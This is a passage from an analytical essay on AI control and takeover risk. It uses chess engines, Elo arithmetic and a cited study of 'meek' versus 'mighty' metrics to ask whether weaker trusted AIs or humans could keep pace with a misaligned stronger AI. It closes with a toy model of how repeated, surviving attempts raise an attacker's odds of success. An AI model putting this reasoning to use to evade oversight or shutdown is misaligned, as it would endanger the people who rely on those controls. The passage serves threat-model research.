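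The most promising reply uses proof. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could produce far more provably secure software. They also note that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so a person or a weaker AI may be able to verify the work of a stronger one. A security proof resembles a weak solution to a game, because it holds against every attacker, including those much smarter than whoever wrote it. But it covers only what it describes, so an attacker could still exploit a hardware fault or a careless employee.

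An attacker's blind spots might also help a defender, but only if the defender can find them and create the situations that expose them. People managed this with KataGo's blind spot for loops, but they have never managed to steer Stockfish into enough fortresses to save themselves. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* uses Stockfish's trouble with fortresses to argue that an AI could fail at some puzzles that people find easy and still be capable of taking over the world.

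### Would a weaker, trusted AI keep up?

titotal suggests that people might use a less intelligent but more controllable AI to defeat a misaligned one. This would be easier if the weaker system gradually caught up. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, examine when that happens. They compare a developer whose spending on computation grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the computation effectively available to each grows exponentially, but at different rates.

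Let P(C) be the performance that a system reaches with computation C. Fogelson and colleagues assume that P is smooth and never falls as C rises. They call a measure "meek" if the gap always closes in the end:

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as time t increases,

where C₀ is the starting computation, a is the slower yearly growth factor and b the faster one. The name refers to the meek inheriting the earth. Measures on which the gap never closes are "mighty".

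Any measure with an upper limit is meek. Performance can't keep rising without reaching or approaching some maximum, so both developers approach the same one. For a measure without a limit, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if

P(C)/log log C → 0 as C increases.

To see where the double logarithm comes from, suppose both developers start with one unit of computation, which grows tenfold a year for one and a hundredfold for the other. After t years they have 10^t and 10^(2t) units. The base-10 logarithms of these amounts are t and 2t, which still move apart. Taking logarithms again gives log t and log t + 0.30, which stay 0.30 apart. The gap shrinks toward zero if a measure grows more slowly than log log C, and otherwise it persists.

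Very little that people care about grows that slowly. In base 10, log log C rises from 1 to 2 only when C goes from 10^10 to 10^100. Elo ratings that rise linearly with log C grow far faster than the threshold, so the gap between the two developers' programs would keep widening. If the programs reach perfect play, as in Jones's experiments with Hex, ratings stop rising and the gap closes.

Win rates behave differently from strength because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose that the odds of winning are proportional to computation, that there are no draws and that the game has no ceiling within reach. Both AIs also play a fixed opponent, which is as strong as either of them would be with 100,000 units. With the same growth as before, their results are:

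| Year | Weaker AI beats the fixed opponent | Stronger AI beats the fixed opponent | Weaker AI beats the stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 9% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 50% | Over 99.9% | 0.001% |
| 6 | 91% | Over 99.9% | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 0.00001% |

By the seventh year, the two AIs are almost equally good at beating the fixed opponent, but the weaker one wins only one in ten million games against the stronger. The gap between the first two columns of results grows to about 90 percentage points before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the leader may be far ahead for a long period before results converge.

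A trusted AI could therefore catch up on defensive tasks that stay the same, such as checking a certain kind of proof or recognising a known method of attack. But it wouldn't catch up if it had to outplay an attacker that kept improving, unless both were approaching the ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues add that attack and defence may call for different abilities. An AI that is slightly better at finding security flaws may face another AI that is slightly better at repairing them, and a theorem about a single measure can't predict which side wins.

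The closing gap is worrying if people are the fixed opponent. An ordinary phone can now beat the world chess champion, so winning that match no longer requires the strongest engine. If defeating humanity had a similar threshold, many developers' systems would eventually cross it. Fogelson and colleagues note that the danger would then depend on whether one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe or many aligned ones can together prevent it.

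The same improvement can look small on one measure and large on another. An AI that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row without one. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises its accuracy per step only from 99% to 99.9%, but it then has an even chance of completing about 693. For a plan that fails after a single mistake, the number of steps the AI can complete is the more useful measure, and it has no built-in limit.

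The argument also depends on the weaker developer sharing in the general progress of hardware and algorithms, which it might not do if the leader kept its discoveries secret. It also requires the leader's computation to keep growing faster. Fogelson and colleagues proved that the same measures are meek if computation grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence then takes longer.

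### A toy model of repeated attempts

The Elo formula can combine skill, resources and repeated attempts in one simple model. Let G be the attacker's lead in skill, measured in Elo points, and H the value of its handicap on the same scale. The attacker's score in one attempt is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−(G − H)/400)).

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the handicap exceeds the lead in skill by 400 points, p is 1/11, or about 9%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (10/11)^10, or about 61%.

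| Handicap minus skill lead (Elo) | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 400 | 9.1% | 61% | 99.99% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When success is unlikely, making ten times as many attempts offsets a handicap of about 400 Elo points. A defence that looks strong against one attempt may therefore be weak against many. The attempts needn't all come from the same AI, since several developers could each lose control of a system.

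The figures are illustrations, because nobody can measure G or H for a conflict with an AI. Treating the score as a chance of success also assumes there are no draws. In chess, an attacker could score 0.09 by drawing 18% of games and winning none, in which case a defender who needs only a draw would always succeed.

The model also treats the handicap as a fixed number of points, but in chess an extra knight is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one. The value also depends on how a program was trained, as Leela's odds bots showed. Increasing G might therefore also reduce H, if a more skilful attacker were better at overcoming its disadvantages.

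An attacker can try again only if it survives failure. If people shut it down and destroy every copy after the first attempt, the relevant figure is 9%, not 61%. A defender may be unable to recover from even one loss.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. If all ten attempts depend on the same hidden weakness, they either all succeed or all fail, and the overall chance stays at 9%. Each side may also learn from failed attempts. If the handicap starts 400 points above the skill lead and defenders add 200 points to this margin after every failure, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 13%, compared with 61% when the margin stays fixed. If the attacker learns more and the margin shrinks by 200 points after every failure, the chance rises above 99.9%.
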